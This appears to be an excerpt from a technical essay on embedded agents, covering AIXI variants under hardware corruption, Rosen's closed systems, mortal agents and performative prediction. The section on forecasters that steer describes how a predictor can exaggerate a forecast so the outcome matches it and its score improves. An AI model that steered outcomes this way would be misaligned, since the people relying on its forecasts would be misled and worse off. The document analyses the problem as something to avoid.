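### Hardened AIXI and joint prediction

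Wyeth describes two agents that handle this better. The first, hardened AIXI, which he invented with Hutter, is named after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. Before each decision, it goes through its percepts from the beginning and recalculates what it would have chosen at every step. It then learns from these choices instead of the actions that occurred. The robot's record now contains ten cases of "leave", of which six worked, so the fault looks like a property of the room.

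Let $f(a' \mid a)$ be the probability that a chosen action $a$ turns into $a'$, and let $\mu$ be the real environment. Leaving out the history, hardened AIXI in effect faces the environment

$$\mu_f(e \mid a) = \sum_{a'} f(a' \mid a)\,\mu(e \mid a')$$

This is an ordinary environment with an unreliable control. If the corruption follows a computable rule, AIXI's hypothesis class already includes it. The agent doesn't need to represent its own hardware as the cause, but it must reconstruct its whole past at every step.

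Wyeth's other agent, self-reflective AIXI, is joint AIXI with a reflective oracle and Self-AIXI's one-step planning. With a single set of hypotheses $\xi$ about actions and percepts, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[\,\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\middle|\; h, a\right]$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the weight of the reward in cycle $i$. The only maximum is over the current action, and the forecast of later actions includes any that radiation might change. A robot that has often stayed in hot rooms against its own interest will expect to do so again, and will value entering them less.

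Wyeth argues that Self-AIXI's separate beliefs about its policy and its environment make little difference when it and self-reflective AIXI both have a reflective oracle, because the two agents' forecasts then differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can learn that its actions and environment are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they are not.

The repaired agents behave differently when a fault changes commands in a consistent way, as when a faulty server reverses every fan command.

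| | AIXI | Hardened AIXI | Self-reflective AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past actions it learns from | Those that occurred | Those it calculates it would have chosen | Those that occurred |
| Its own later actions | Assumes it will choose the best, and that they will happen | Assumes it will choose the best, but that some may fail | Predicts them from experience |
| Wants fast fans, but commands are reversed | Sends "fast" and gets slow fans | Learns to send "slow" | Sends "fast" and gets slow fans |

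Wyeth defends the last entry by arguing that a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants if it has control. That may be reasonable as philosophy, but hardened AIXI would serve the clinic better. Self-reflective AIXI does well when corruption is occasional noise, and its choice of action makes no difference when it has lost control completely. Wyeth's argument that self-reflective AIXI learns the right values assumes that corruption always leaves every action some fixed chance of happening.

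### The overheating calculation

The cooling controller can now compare two plans for a hot afternoon. Running the servers at full load gives a reward of 10 now but has a 20% chance of overheating the processor. Throttling (slowing) them gives a reward of 6 with no risk. Later rewards total 50 if the controller stays in control and 10 if heat corrupts its commands.

An agent that plans like AIXI expects the full 50 in either case, while an agent that predicts its own actions takes into account the chance of losing control.

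| | Ignoring corruption | Including corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | $10 + 50 = 60$ | $10 + 0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 10 = 52$ |
| Throttle | $6 + 50 = 56$ | $6 + 50 = 56$ |

Including corruption reverses the choice. The two plans break even when the chance of overheating is 10%, since losing control reduces the total reward by 40 and throttling reduces it by 4. If overheating permanently stopped the controller and all later rewards were zero, full load would be worth 50 and the break-even chance would fall to 8%.

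The calculation treats control as something the controller either has or lacks, but real hardware often wears out slowly. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a draft research agenda, suggests one way to model this. In its model, an agent has capacities for sensing, acting and computing, and each capacity at the next step depends on its current value and the agent's actions. A designer could adapt this by making computing capacity depend on temperature too. If each hour at full load took 1% off the processor's remaining speed, fifty hours would leave it at about 61% of its original speed. Csaky does not discuss corrupted actions, so the designer would still need a rule linking lost capacity to wrong commands.

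### The cost of doubting oneself

An agent that predicts its own mistakes can also expect mistakes it would never make. Wyeth illustrates this with the "sink or swim" problem, which he credits to a researcher who uses the name Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to get to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

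Suppose staying put is worth 8, reaching the other island is worth 10, and drowning is worth −100. If an agent is 95% sure it would swim, the expected value of jumping is $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. It would jump only if it were more than about 98% sure.

AIXI would not doubt itself in this way, because it assumes that it will carry out its plan. But the same assumption makes the robot go back into the radiation. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent trade-offs.

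Dogmatic beliefs about the environment can also make AIXI too cautious. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of the universal machine on which AIXI's prior is based can make it misbehave drastically. In sink or swim, by contrast, the agent's doubts are about its own behaviour, which its designers control.

### An optimality proof with a gap

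Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves the problem, but later added a note that his theorem is "currently broken". The theorem concerns an agent that, in a deterministic environment, assigns a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ to the truth about both the environment and its own policy. If $\delta$ is small enough, the agent's one-step choices are supposed to be close to the best possible long-term plan.

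The proof replaces the value of the agent's own later behaviour with the value of the best later actions, one step at a time. This works only if the agent correctly values the actions it does not take. Its estimates for those actions can be too low, because its self-trust is a belief about what it actually does.

Sink or swim appears to be a counterexample. An agent could be almost certain that it will stay on the island, and be right, so its self-trust is as high as the theorem requires. It could also believe that it would sink if it jumped. Nothing in its experience contradicts this belief, so it stays, and its behaviour remains far from the best plan. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks that "cooperative" oracles, a special kind of reflective oracle, might make it possible to repair.

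No repair seems to have appeared, and no title in Wyeth's list of posts up to August 2026 mentions one. The closest result is in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, where Kim and Lee (2026) change Self-AIXI so that it takes a random action with some small probability $\tau$. They prove that this agent eventually comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour. The proof requires a grain of truth, but not the assumption about unusual behaviour that weakened the original proof for Self-AIXI.

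Random actions close the gap because they give the agent some chance of trying every short plan. With $|A|$ possible actions, the agent follows any particular sequence of $L$ actions with probability at least $(\tau/|A|)^L$. For a sequence of three with two possible actions and $\tau = 0.02$, this minimum is one in a million. Because it never falls to zero, the agent's forecasts about such sequences must become accurate too. Kim and Lee then show that an agent that makes nearly the best single choice everywhere within a long enough horizon follows nearly the best overall plan.

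This result does not repair Wyeth's theorem, because it concerns a different agent and guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. Random actions also endanger hardware, as they do in Thompson sampling. An agent that explored this way would eventually jump into the water, but it would sometimes choose to sink. A controller that set the fans once a minute with $\tau = 0.02$ would issue about 29 random commands a day, including on the hottest afternoons.

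### Damage to the self-model

In all of these theories, corruption happens after the agent has chosen. The agent's memory, forecasts and comparison of values are always intact, but an overheated processor could damage any of them.

Suppose that heat changes the controller's stored estimate of the overheating risk from 20% to 2%. The controller now calculates the value of full load as $10 + 0.98 \times 50 + 0.02 \times 10 = 59.2$, which is more than the 56 from throttling, so it runs the servers at full load. This heats the processor further and makes more errors likely. The controller carries out its chosen action perfectly, so the failure would not appear in a model of action corruption alone.

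Engineers could store three copies of the estimate and have the controller use whichever value at least two of them share. If each copy were independently wrong 1% of the time, two or more would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But heat in one processor would probably affect all three copies at once, and that processor would also have to compare them. Robots that relearn their own bodies after damage avoid this problem only if the damage doesn't affect the computer that does the learning.

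Hardened AIXI has a related weakness because it has to recalculate its past choices correctly. A practical controller would only approximate the best choice, and a later version might approximate it better than an earlier one. The later version could then calculate that it would have chosen differently in the past, and mistake the earlier version's ordinary limitations for corruption.

An agent's sensors and rewards can go wrong too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) finds that traditional reinforcement learning does poorly when an agent's rewards may be corrupt, even under strong simplifying assumptions. If the corruption comes from systematic sensor errors, richer data can sometimes solve the problem completely, but the agent still needs a working processor to interpret that data.

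### Failures that leave no evidence

An agent can learn from a corrupted command if it is still running afterwards, but it cannot learn from its own termination. Suppose the controller gives equal weight to two hypotheses that predict the same readings, except that under one of them each cycle carries a 10% risk of permanent shutdown. Surviving 20 cycles multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, so the controller now favours the safe hypothesis by about 8 to 1. Any controller that survives that long will reach the same conclusion, even if the risk is real.

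Martin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to AIXI. The longer it survives in a risky computable environment, the more it favours a version of that environment without the risk, and its estimate of the chance of death on its actual path tends to zero. AIXI becomes overconfident only about risks it has taken and survived, not about actions it avoids. If one action is perfectly safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that the cliff is harmless and can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

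This makes a long record of safe running a bad guide to the cooling controller's risk of a fatal fault. Of 100 controllers that each faced a 10% risk of such a fault in every cycle, about 12 would still be running after 20 cycles, and each of those would have raised its estimate of its own safety. The engineers can count the 88 that failed, so they would have to supply the correct estimate.

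## Agents that produce their own conditions of operation

The cooling controller depends on a server, a power supply and a program, all provided by people. It would not make or repair any of them, however well it modelled them. A living cell makes much of what it depends on, including the enzymes that run its chemistry and the membrane that holds them together, and it replaces both as they wear out. Theoretical biologists have tried since the 1950s to describe the organisation that makes this possible, and some argue that no computer program could have it.

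### Closed loops of production

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system autopoietic if it continually produces the parts it consists of, including its own boundary. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016) contrasts such a system with von Neumann's self-copying machine, which builds a separate copy that then stays as it is. Most parts of an autopoietic system decay quickly, so it has to keep rebuilding itself. Its molecules change all the time, but the network of processes that make one another possible stays constant.

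Shirt-Ediss illustrates such a network with four chemical reactions. Reaction 1 makes a substance that reactions 2 and 3 use up. Reaction 2 makes the catalyst for reaction 1, and reaction 3 makes the catalyst for reaction 2. If any of these three stops for good, the other two stop too. Reaction 4 only consumes a product of reaction 3, so it depends on the other three, but they carry on without it.

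The three reactions have organisational closure because each needs something that the others make. They still need raw material from outside, as a cell needs food. A cell also has to build a membrane, but its loop of production can extend beyond that membrane. A spider's web lies outside the spider and helps to keep it alive, so Shirt-Ediss counts part of the environment as belonging to the system. A designer who used closure to find an agent's boundary might therefore place it somewhere different from a designer who used the agent's casing.

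### Rosen's metabolism-repair systems

Robert Rosen began work on a mathematical version of this idea in 1958. Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, sets it out step by step. A metabolism $f$ turns materials from a set $A$ into products in a set $B$. Because $f$ wears out, the system needs a repair map $\Phi$, which uses a product to make a new $f$. But $\Phi$ wears out too, so the system needs a replication map $\beta$, which uses $f$ to make a new $\Phi$. If $H(X, Y)$ stands for the admissible maps from $X$ to $Y$, the whole chain is

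$$A \xrightarrow{\;f\;} B \xrightarrow{\;\Phi\;} H(A,B) \xrightarrow{\;\beta\;} H(B, H(A,B))$$

Something must then repair $\beta$, and so on without end. Rosen solved this by having a product $b$ perform the function of $\beta$, so that $f$ makes $b$, $b$ remakes $\Phi$, and $\Phi$ remakes $f$. He called such a system "closed to efficient causation". An efficient cause is what brings about a change, such as an enzyme, as opposed to the material that changes.

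It is not obvious how a product could act as a map. Rosen started from evaluation, the operation of applying a repair map to a given product:

$$\epsilon_b(\Phi) = \Phi(b)$$

For a fixed $b$, evaluation takes a repair map to the metabolism it makes. Rosen needed a way to get from the metabolism back to the repair map.

The smallest interesting case has two materials and two products, so $A$ and $B$ are both $\{0, 1\}$. The admissible metabolisms are identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and negation, which swaps 0 and 1. There are four possible repair maps.

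| Repair map | Makes from product 0 | Makes from product 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P | identity | negation |
| Q | negation | identity |
| R | identity | identity |
| S | negation | negation |

Suppose that P and Q are the only admissible repair maps. If the product is 0 and the metabolism is identity, the repair map must be P, since Q would have made negation, so replication is determined. A system with input 0, identity as its metabolism and P as its repair map can therefore restore all its components. Identity turns 0 into 0, P uses that 0 to make identity, and 0 and identity together determine P.

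If all four repair maps are admissible, the same product and metabolism could have come from either P or R, so the system cannot determine which to rebuild. Rebuilding the wrong one would have no effect as long as the product was 0. But if the input changed to 1, identity would produce 1, and P would then replace identity with negation, while R would keep it.

So Rosen needs an extra assumption, that no two admissible repair maps make the same metabolism from the same product. This is very restrictive, because with ten products and ten metabolisms, at most ten of the $10^{10}$ possible repair maps can be admissible. Shirt-Ediss knows of no concrete chemical system that satisfies this assumption. He finds that without it, Rosen's systems look the same as chemical networks that make all their own catalysts.

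Siekmann goes further and argues that no derivation was needed. A replication map only has to turn the current $f$ into the current $\Phi$, so a modeller can choose any map that does this and assign it to some product without using evaluation. In the example with four repair maps, the modeller could stipulate that product 0 turns identity into P. Closure is then a postulate about living things that biologists have to test, not a consequence of the construction. This seems right, and it means Rosen's mathematics cannot show that anything is closed.

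A later model by the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr avoids the restriction. According to López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, some of the model's machinery follows separately stored instructions, and some has the information it needs built in. A single stored bit would also settle the small example by recording whether to rebuild P or R. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) points out that a system like Hofmeyr's can change the form of its parts and remain closed. That would matter for an agent that updates its own program, because it usually needs something other than an exact copy of the old version.

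### Whether a program can be closed

Rosen concluded that an organism is not a machine and that no machine can fully simulate one. He called a function simulable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, always halts with the right answer. His former student Aloisius Louie has defended Rosen's conclusion and reworked the proofs. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* (Gatherer and Galpin, 2013) traces the argument to circular definitions, in which $f$ depends on $\Phi$, which depends on $b$, which depends on $f$.

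Circular definitions do not by themselves prevent computation. This Python program satisfies all three of Rosen's equations:

```
def f(x): return b
def b(x): return phi
def phi(x): return f
```

For any material $a$, `f(a)` returns `b`, `phi(b)` returns `f`, and `b(f)` returns `phi`, and each call finishes at once. The solution is trivial because every function ignores its input, but it shows that the circular dependency alone is not the obstacle.

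Mossio, Longo and Stewart published a more serious version in 2009. They wrote Rosen's system in the lambda calculus, a formal language of functions that can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, and used recursion to find functions that play the three roles. Gatherer and Galpin report that Cárdenas and colleagues made two replies, that the model leaves out the difference between $B$, all the products of metabolism, and $b$, a product that acts as a catalyst, and that Rosen required the computation to halt. Mossio and his co-authors had already pointed out that the standard definition of a computable function does not require halting on inputs for which the function has no value, so if Rosen's definition is stricter, his conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

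Gatherer and Galpin instead simulated the system as a set of chemical reactions. In their model, $f$ turns $A$ into $B$, $\Phi$ turns $B$ into $f$, and $B$ itself catalyses the conversion of $f$ into $\Phi$. Both $f$ and $\Phi$ decay, and the environment keeps $A$ at 1,000 molecules. Starting with 1,000 molecules of $f$ and none of $B$ or $\Phi$, the model settled at about 495 of $B$, 286 of $f$ and 577 of $\Phi$.

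This balance is delicate. Let $d_f$ and $d_\Phi$ be the decay rates. Setting production equal to loss in their equations gives two conditions that the amount of $B$ must meet:

$$B = 1000 - 10{,}100\,d_f \qquad \text{and} \qquad B^2 = 10{,}100{,}000\,d_\Phi$$

With the rates Gatherer and Galpin chose, 0.05 and 0.02426, both conditions give 495. They also tried a decay rate of 0.07 for $f$. The first condition then gives 293 while the second still gives 495, so no steady state in which any $f$ remains is possible, and the system runs down. Nothing in the loop speeds up production when decay speeds up. A closed system can therefore be bad at sustaining itself, and one that lasted would also need some form of regulation.

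Chance also affects whether the system survives. With other settings, the equations predicted a steady state, but in a simulation with random reactions the system died at time 500. Gatherer and Galpin explain that when molecules are scarce, two kinds can run out at the same time, which stops the whole system.

They do not claim to have refuted Rosen. Louie dismissed an earlier computer model as a simulation that did not reproduce the causal structure of the original, and they accept that he could say the same of theirs. They also treat $B$ and $b$ as one substance, as a model of a single pathway can. Cárdenas and colleagues objected to this simplification in the lambda-calculus version.

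As a compromise, López-Díaz and colleagues propose representing Hofmeyr's system as a group of simple machines that exchange messages. Each machine counts how often a catalyst has worked and dies when the count reaches a fixed limit. They agree with Rosen that no single machine could do what the group does, and conclude that life is "hypercomputational", or beyond the power of ordinary computers. That does not follow from their model, because an ordinary computer can run any finite group of such machines by giving each a turn and passing messages between them.

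*From Maps to Metabolism* restated the strong view in 2026. It accepts that every reaction in a cell may be a mechanism, but holds that Rosen and Louie have proved that the closed whole is not one. It also argues that closure is all or nothing, so adding parts to a machine cannot produce it.

The dispute involves three separate claims: that no program can compute a closed system, that a simulation of a closed system is not itself closed, and that closure has no degrees.

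The claim about computation is the weakest. Rosen's equations have computable solutions, and programs can reproduce the behaviour of closed chemical networks, at least in simplified form. *Integral Biomathics* (2007) reports that some critics think Rosen's central proof is wrong. Some of his defenders now make a narrower claim. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, accept that computers can simulate aspects of living things, but use "non-computable" to mean that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence.

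It is much easier to accept that a simulation is not itself closed. Gatherer and Galpin's simulated enzymes replace one another, but they do not maintain the computer that runs them. A cooling controller that restored its own corrupted code would still need somebody to replace its processor. This does not rule out an artificial system whose physical parts made one another. *From Maps to Metabolism* itself allows that a non-biological system could in principle have the organisation it describes as essential.

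Closure can be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, depending on what a designer wants to measure. If it means that a system makes all its catalysts, a system is either closed or not, but one that makes nine of its ten catalysts still differs from one that makes none. López-Díaz and colleagues describe a simplified version of Hofmeyr's system that splits into two components, only one of which is closed. Shirt-Ediss notes that large chemical networks often contain smaller self-sustaining ones, so losing one reaction doesn't necessarily destroy the whole network. Two closed systems can therefore differ in how much damage they survive.

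A graded measure would be more useful to the engineers. Suppose the controller depends on its temperature, stored settings, program, hardware and power supply. It keeps the temperature down and could restore its settings from a backup, so it maintains two of the five. This count treats all dependencies as equally urgent. Another measure is how long the controller would keep running if all outside maintenance stopped. With four hours of battery power and no other supply, it would run for at most four hours, even if it could repair everything else.

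### Artificial agents that can wear out

Some recent artificial agents have bodies that can fail, though the agents do not make their own parts. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, August 2026) describes an "embodied mortal agent" that has to talk other agents into protecting it. Its simulated body starts with 350 units of health, which can fall but never rise, and the agent's life ends permanently when its health reaches zero.

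In each encounter, a partner makes a request in either a polite or a businesslike style. The agent can say nothing, refuse while appealing for protection, answer and appeal for protection, or answer and propose protection as a fair exchange. If the agent says anything, the partner then decides whether to protect it. An unprotected agent initially loses about 4 units of health per encounter to ageing. Refusing with an appeal reduces health by 0.25 units, and answering in either way reduces it by 1.75. All damage grows as health falls, and is twice as severe near death.

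The agent learns from experience how likely each reply is to win protection from each partner. It combines this with a model of its body and usually picks the reply that promises the longest remaining life. Near full health, an answer that wins protection with probability $p$ costs

$$1.75 + 4(1 - p)$$

units on average. This is better than silence if $p$ is more than about 0.44.

Chen and Chen trained two populations of agents for 60 encounters each. In one, partners tended to protect agents that answered polite requests with an appeal and businesslike requests with an exchange. In the other, partners tended to protect agents that did the reverse. The two populations learned opposite habits and kept them when unfamiliar partners made new requests. After training, the agents lived about 1.4 to 1.6 encounters (5% to 6%) longer than agents that ignored who was asking and in what style.

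The agent's knowledge of its own body mattered less. Chen and Chen moved trained agents from a body with about 50 encounters left to one with about 1, keeping everything else the same. The move shifted only about 5 percentage points of probability from some replies to others, compared with a version that could not see its health. This is probably because frailty in their design multiplies every kind of damage by the same factor, so the best reply is much the same at most levels of health.

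In another test, Chen and Chen restored the agent's health after every encounter. The agent's words still affected whether partners protected it, but no longer affected its health in the next encounter. The missing effect on health follows directly from the reset, so it is better evidence that the simulation works as intended than evidence about mortality.

Chen and Chen acknowledge that they tested only one set-up, with scripted partners and four possible replies. The agent's body is a single number, and the agent knows in advance how that number changes. They describe self-production and organisational closure as a stronger goal that they did not attempt.

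For a theory of embedded agents, the most important limit is that damage never affects the part of the agent that learns and chooses. An agent with 5 units of health calculates as accurately as one with 350. If an experimenter lowered the agent's true health but kept its health reading the same, it would choose as before until it died. Its health is therefore mostly an observation and becomes a dependency only at zero, whereas an overheating processor can impair an agent's calculations well before it stops.

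Chen and Chen also identify six earlier systems in which agents communicate and can run out of something they need. In one, four language-model agents lose power every turn and can transfer it to one another, and any agent that reaches zero shuts down permanently. These agents, too, can fail only inside a simulation, which keeps running after they fail.

Mortal computation removes this separation by tying an agent's survival to the physical material that carries out its computation. Chen and Chen cite a distinction between the end of an episode, after which the experimenter resets an ordinary reinforcement learner, and a truly mortal ending, after which nothing can restore the agent. By this standard the cooling controller is not mortal, because the engineers can install a copy of its program on another server. This is better for the clinic, which needs its servers cooled whether or not a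 particular controller survives.

An agent made partly of living material does not necessarily maintain itself. *From Maps to Metabolism* describes a mobile robot controlled by rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back commands. However, engineers had built the body and connected the neurons to it, and the robot as a whole did not produce or maintain its own parts.

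### Whether self-production needs a self-model

Enactivists, who hold that organisms and their environments continually shape each other, can explain self-production without a self-model. As Abramsky and colleagues describe this view, a living system refers to itself through what it does, because its operations maintain and change the organisation that produces them. It can also prepare for the future by synchronising with regular changes around it. For example, a plant whose chemistry followed a daily rhythm could open its leaves at dawn without a description of itself or of the sun.

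On the representational view, a living system uses an internal model of itself and its surroundings. Rosen, who held a version of this view, thought that organisms act on predictions from a model of themselves, so that an expected future state affects what they do now. Abramsky and colleagues add that such a model is never entirely correct, and that its errors can sometimes produce something new. *From Maps to Metabolism* also distinguishes an organism, which makes and repairs its own model, from a company's planning system, which may contain a predictive model but depends on people outside it to build and maintain that model.

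The single-celled organism *Stentor* shows how hard it can be to choose between the two views. *From Maps to Metabolism* reports that *Stentor* contracts when touched, but becomes less likely to contract if the touches continue. It has no nervous system, and the change comes from chemical alterations to its surface receptors. An enactivist can say that the cell has simply changed itself, while someone who favours representations can say that the receptors store a record of recent touches.

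According to *A Tale of Two Principles* (2026), Rosen counted one system as a model of another if the two behave equivalently with respect to a chosen set of measurable quantities. The receptors might count as a model of recent touches under this definition. They would be a self-model only if they also tracked something about the cell's own condition, which this experiment does not show.

Gatherer and Galpin's reactions show that, in the simplest cases, self-production does not require a self-model. The reactions form a loop that remakes its own catalysts, and no part of the loop predicts what the loop will do. Chen and Chen's agent, by contrast, has an accurate model of its body but cannot repair it. The reactions cannot respond when decay speeds up. A self-model could predict the resulting shortage early enough to prevent it, though a simple feedback mechanism might be enough.

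An agent that had both could also repair the model it used to look after itself. Suppose two servers each run a controller and keep a clean copy of the other's program and stored estimates. Each checks the other every hour and restores anything that heat has corrupted. With a 1% chance of corruption each hour, a controller without a backup would last about 100 hours on average. If the faults are independent and each check is reliable, the pair would last about 10,000 hours before both failed in the same hour. The two programs form a closed loop of repair, but they still depend on the same power and the same air, so a hot afternoon could corrupt both at once.

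## Modelling effects on those that depend on the agent

If both controllers failed on a hot afternoon, the booking system would slow down or stop, and some of the clinic's patients would miss appointments. To account for the clinic, a controller would have to represent who depends on the controller, what they can do with and without it, and how they respond to it. A designer can find these dependents by comparing how well people and systems function under different policies. The dependents' responses are harder to model because people change their plans when they learn what the controller expects.

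### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose the controller publishes a forecast $f$ every morning of the share of server capacity that will be free that day, so that users can schedule large jobs such as backups. When it forecasts plenty of free capacity, users submit more jobs and less capacity stays free. A prediction that influences its own outcome is called performative. This one is self-negating, like a forecast of light traffic that draws drivers onto a road. Other performative predictions are self-fulfilling, as when a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently.

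Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Let $R(f)$ be the outcome that follows the forecast $f$, with both between 0 and 1. The forecast is consistent if

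$$f = R(f)$$

If $R$ is continuous, at least one consistent forecast exists. The outcome cannot be below the forecast when $f = 0$ or above it when $f = 1$, so the two must be equal for some $f$ from 0 to 1.

The controller can look for this point without knowing $R$ by publishing each day's actual free capacity as the next day's forecast. The table shows what happens with three kinds of user.

| Free capacity after forecast $f$ | Forecasts on days 1 to 6 | Consistent forecast |
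|---|---|---|
| $0.8 - 0.5f$ | 0.80, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50, 0.55, 0.53 | about 0.53 |
| $0.8 - 1.2f$ | 0.40, 0.32, 0.42, 0.30, 0.44, 0.27 | about 0.36 |
| 0.2 if $f$ is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.90, 0.20, 0.90, 0.20 | none |

In the top row, each correction halves the error and reverses its sign, so the forecasts converge on 0.53. In the middle row, each correction makes the error 1.2 times larger. Free capacity cannot fall below zero, so the forecasts eventually alternate between 0 and 0.8. In the bottom row, users arrive in large numbers whenever the forecast is high and stay away whenever it is low, so every forecast is wrong.

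Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, extend this to machine learning, where a model with parameters $\theta$ makes many predictions at once. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using the model, and let $\ell$ be its loss, a measure of error. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it brings about itself:

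$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z; \theta)$$

Daily correction then becomes repeated retraining on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so $\varepsilon$ must be less than 1. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 in the top row, 1.2 in the middle row, and infinite in the bottom row because of the jump. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

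A more cautious controller can do better than the theorem guarantees. If it moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest outcome, the forecasts in the middle row go from 0.40 to 0.36 to 0.364, which is almost exactly the consistent value. This works because users respond to a higher forecast in ways that lower the outcome. If they instead raised the outcome by 1.2 times any increase in the forecast, half-corrections would still move the forecast away from the consistent value, though more slowly than full corrections.

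Real users would probably not all switch at exactly 0.5 either. If the share who flood in rises steadily from none at a forecast of 0.45 to all at 0.55, the response is continuous and a forecast of about 0.506 is consistent. But near that point, free capacity falls by seven times any increase in the forecast, so the controller would settle there only if it corrected less than a quarter of the gap each day.

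### Forecasters that steer

A forecaster can also reduce its error by changing the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its expected loss on the data that results from its own use:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta)$$

"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show that the model with the lowest performative risk need not be stable. The same numbers can describe a self-fulfilling forecast of slowdowns at the clinic. On a hot day, a slowdown has a 70% chance if the controller forecasts 50%. Every 10 points the forecast rises above 50% add 2 points to the chance of a slowdown, because staff rush to enter bookings early.

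| Forecast | Actual chance of a slowdown | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The forecast of 75% is consistent, but an exaggerated forecast of 83% scores better because it makes slowdowns more certain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that the problem also affects scoring rules that normally reward honesty. It is safer to treat the outcome as fixed while choosing the forecast, then repeat with the new outcome. This leads to an honest forecast. If several forecasts are consistent, the one reached depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on which scores best.

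A consistent forecast can have the worst possible score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 50% after a forecast of 50%, and rises or falls with the forecast by 8 points for every 10. Only the 50% forecast is consistent, meaning that it matches the chance it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 100% would raise the chance to 90% and cut the error to 0.10. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a general version of this result for forecasts that pass every check of calibration, which compares predicted chances with how often events happen.

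The clinic is much better off with a 50% chance of a slowdown than with a 90% chance, so here the forecast with the worse score is better for its staff. In another case it might be the other way round. Neither consistency nor low error measures whether a forecast helps the people who use it.

When several forecasts are consistent, the forecaster has to choose between them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a company founder who asks how likely her business is to succeed. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true, because investors read them too. A capable system could learn to pick whichever answer suited it. Heitzig would take away this choice by having the system report a set of values $C$. If $R(C)$ is now the outcome that follows the publication of $C$, the system must report the smallest set for which

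$$C = \{R(C') : C' \subseteq C\}$$

Whichever part of the set a reader relies on, the outcome will still be in the set.

This gives an answer even when a high forecast attracts so many users that it becomes false. Suppose users act on the lowest value in the report, and leave 0.9 free if the controller publishes nothing. The construction starts with the empty report, which leads to 0.9. Publishing 0.9 leads to 0.2, so the set must also contain 0.2. Publishing 0.2 alone, or both values, leads to 0.9 again, so the set $\{0.2, 0.9\}$ is complete. This report is correct but not very useful to somebody planning a backup. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists, and that it is a single number if the forecast has no effect. Randomising, as reflective oracles do, also handles responses that have no consistent forecast.

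### Measuring effects on others

The controller therefore needs a separate measure of how its actions affect its dependents. Several proposals come from research on side effects, the unintended damage an agent causes while pursuing its task. They differ in whose abilities they count and how much the agent must know about what people want.

One idea is to penalise an agent for closing off future options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the penalty on how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states of the world. Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward the agent for staying able to complete tasks that it might get later. In the simplest version, an agent that finishes its current task in state $s$ gets an extra reward of

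$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, $V_i^*(s)$ is how well the agent could do at it from $s$, and $\beta$ is a weight. Suppose the next task is equally likely to be cooling an overnight backup or cooling a full day of bookings, and $\beta$ is 10. If the controller wears out a fan and cuts its chance of completing the second task from 1 to 0.6, its extra reward falls from 10 to 8. It has a reason to spare the fan even though nobody listed worn fans as a kind of damage.

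The formula counts only what the agent itself could do. A cooling controller can never take bookings by telephone, so by this measure it would lose nothing if the clinic's staff could no longer take them.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count what other agents could do. Their agent has its own reward $r_1$ and a probability distribution over value functions $V$, which describe how well others could do from each state. When it finishes in state $s'$, it receives

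$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

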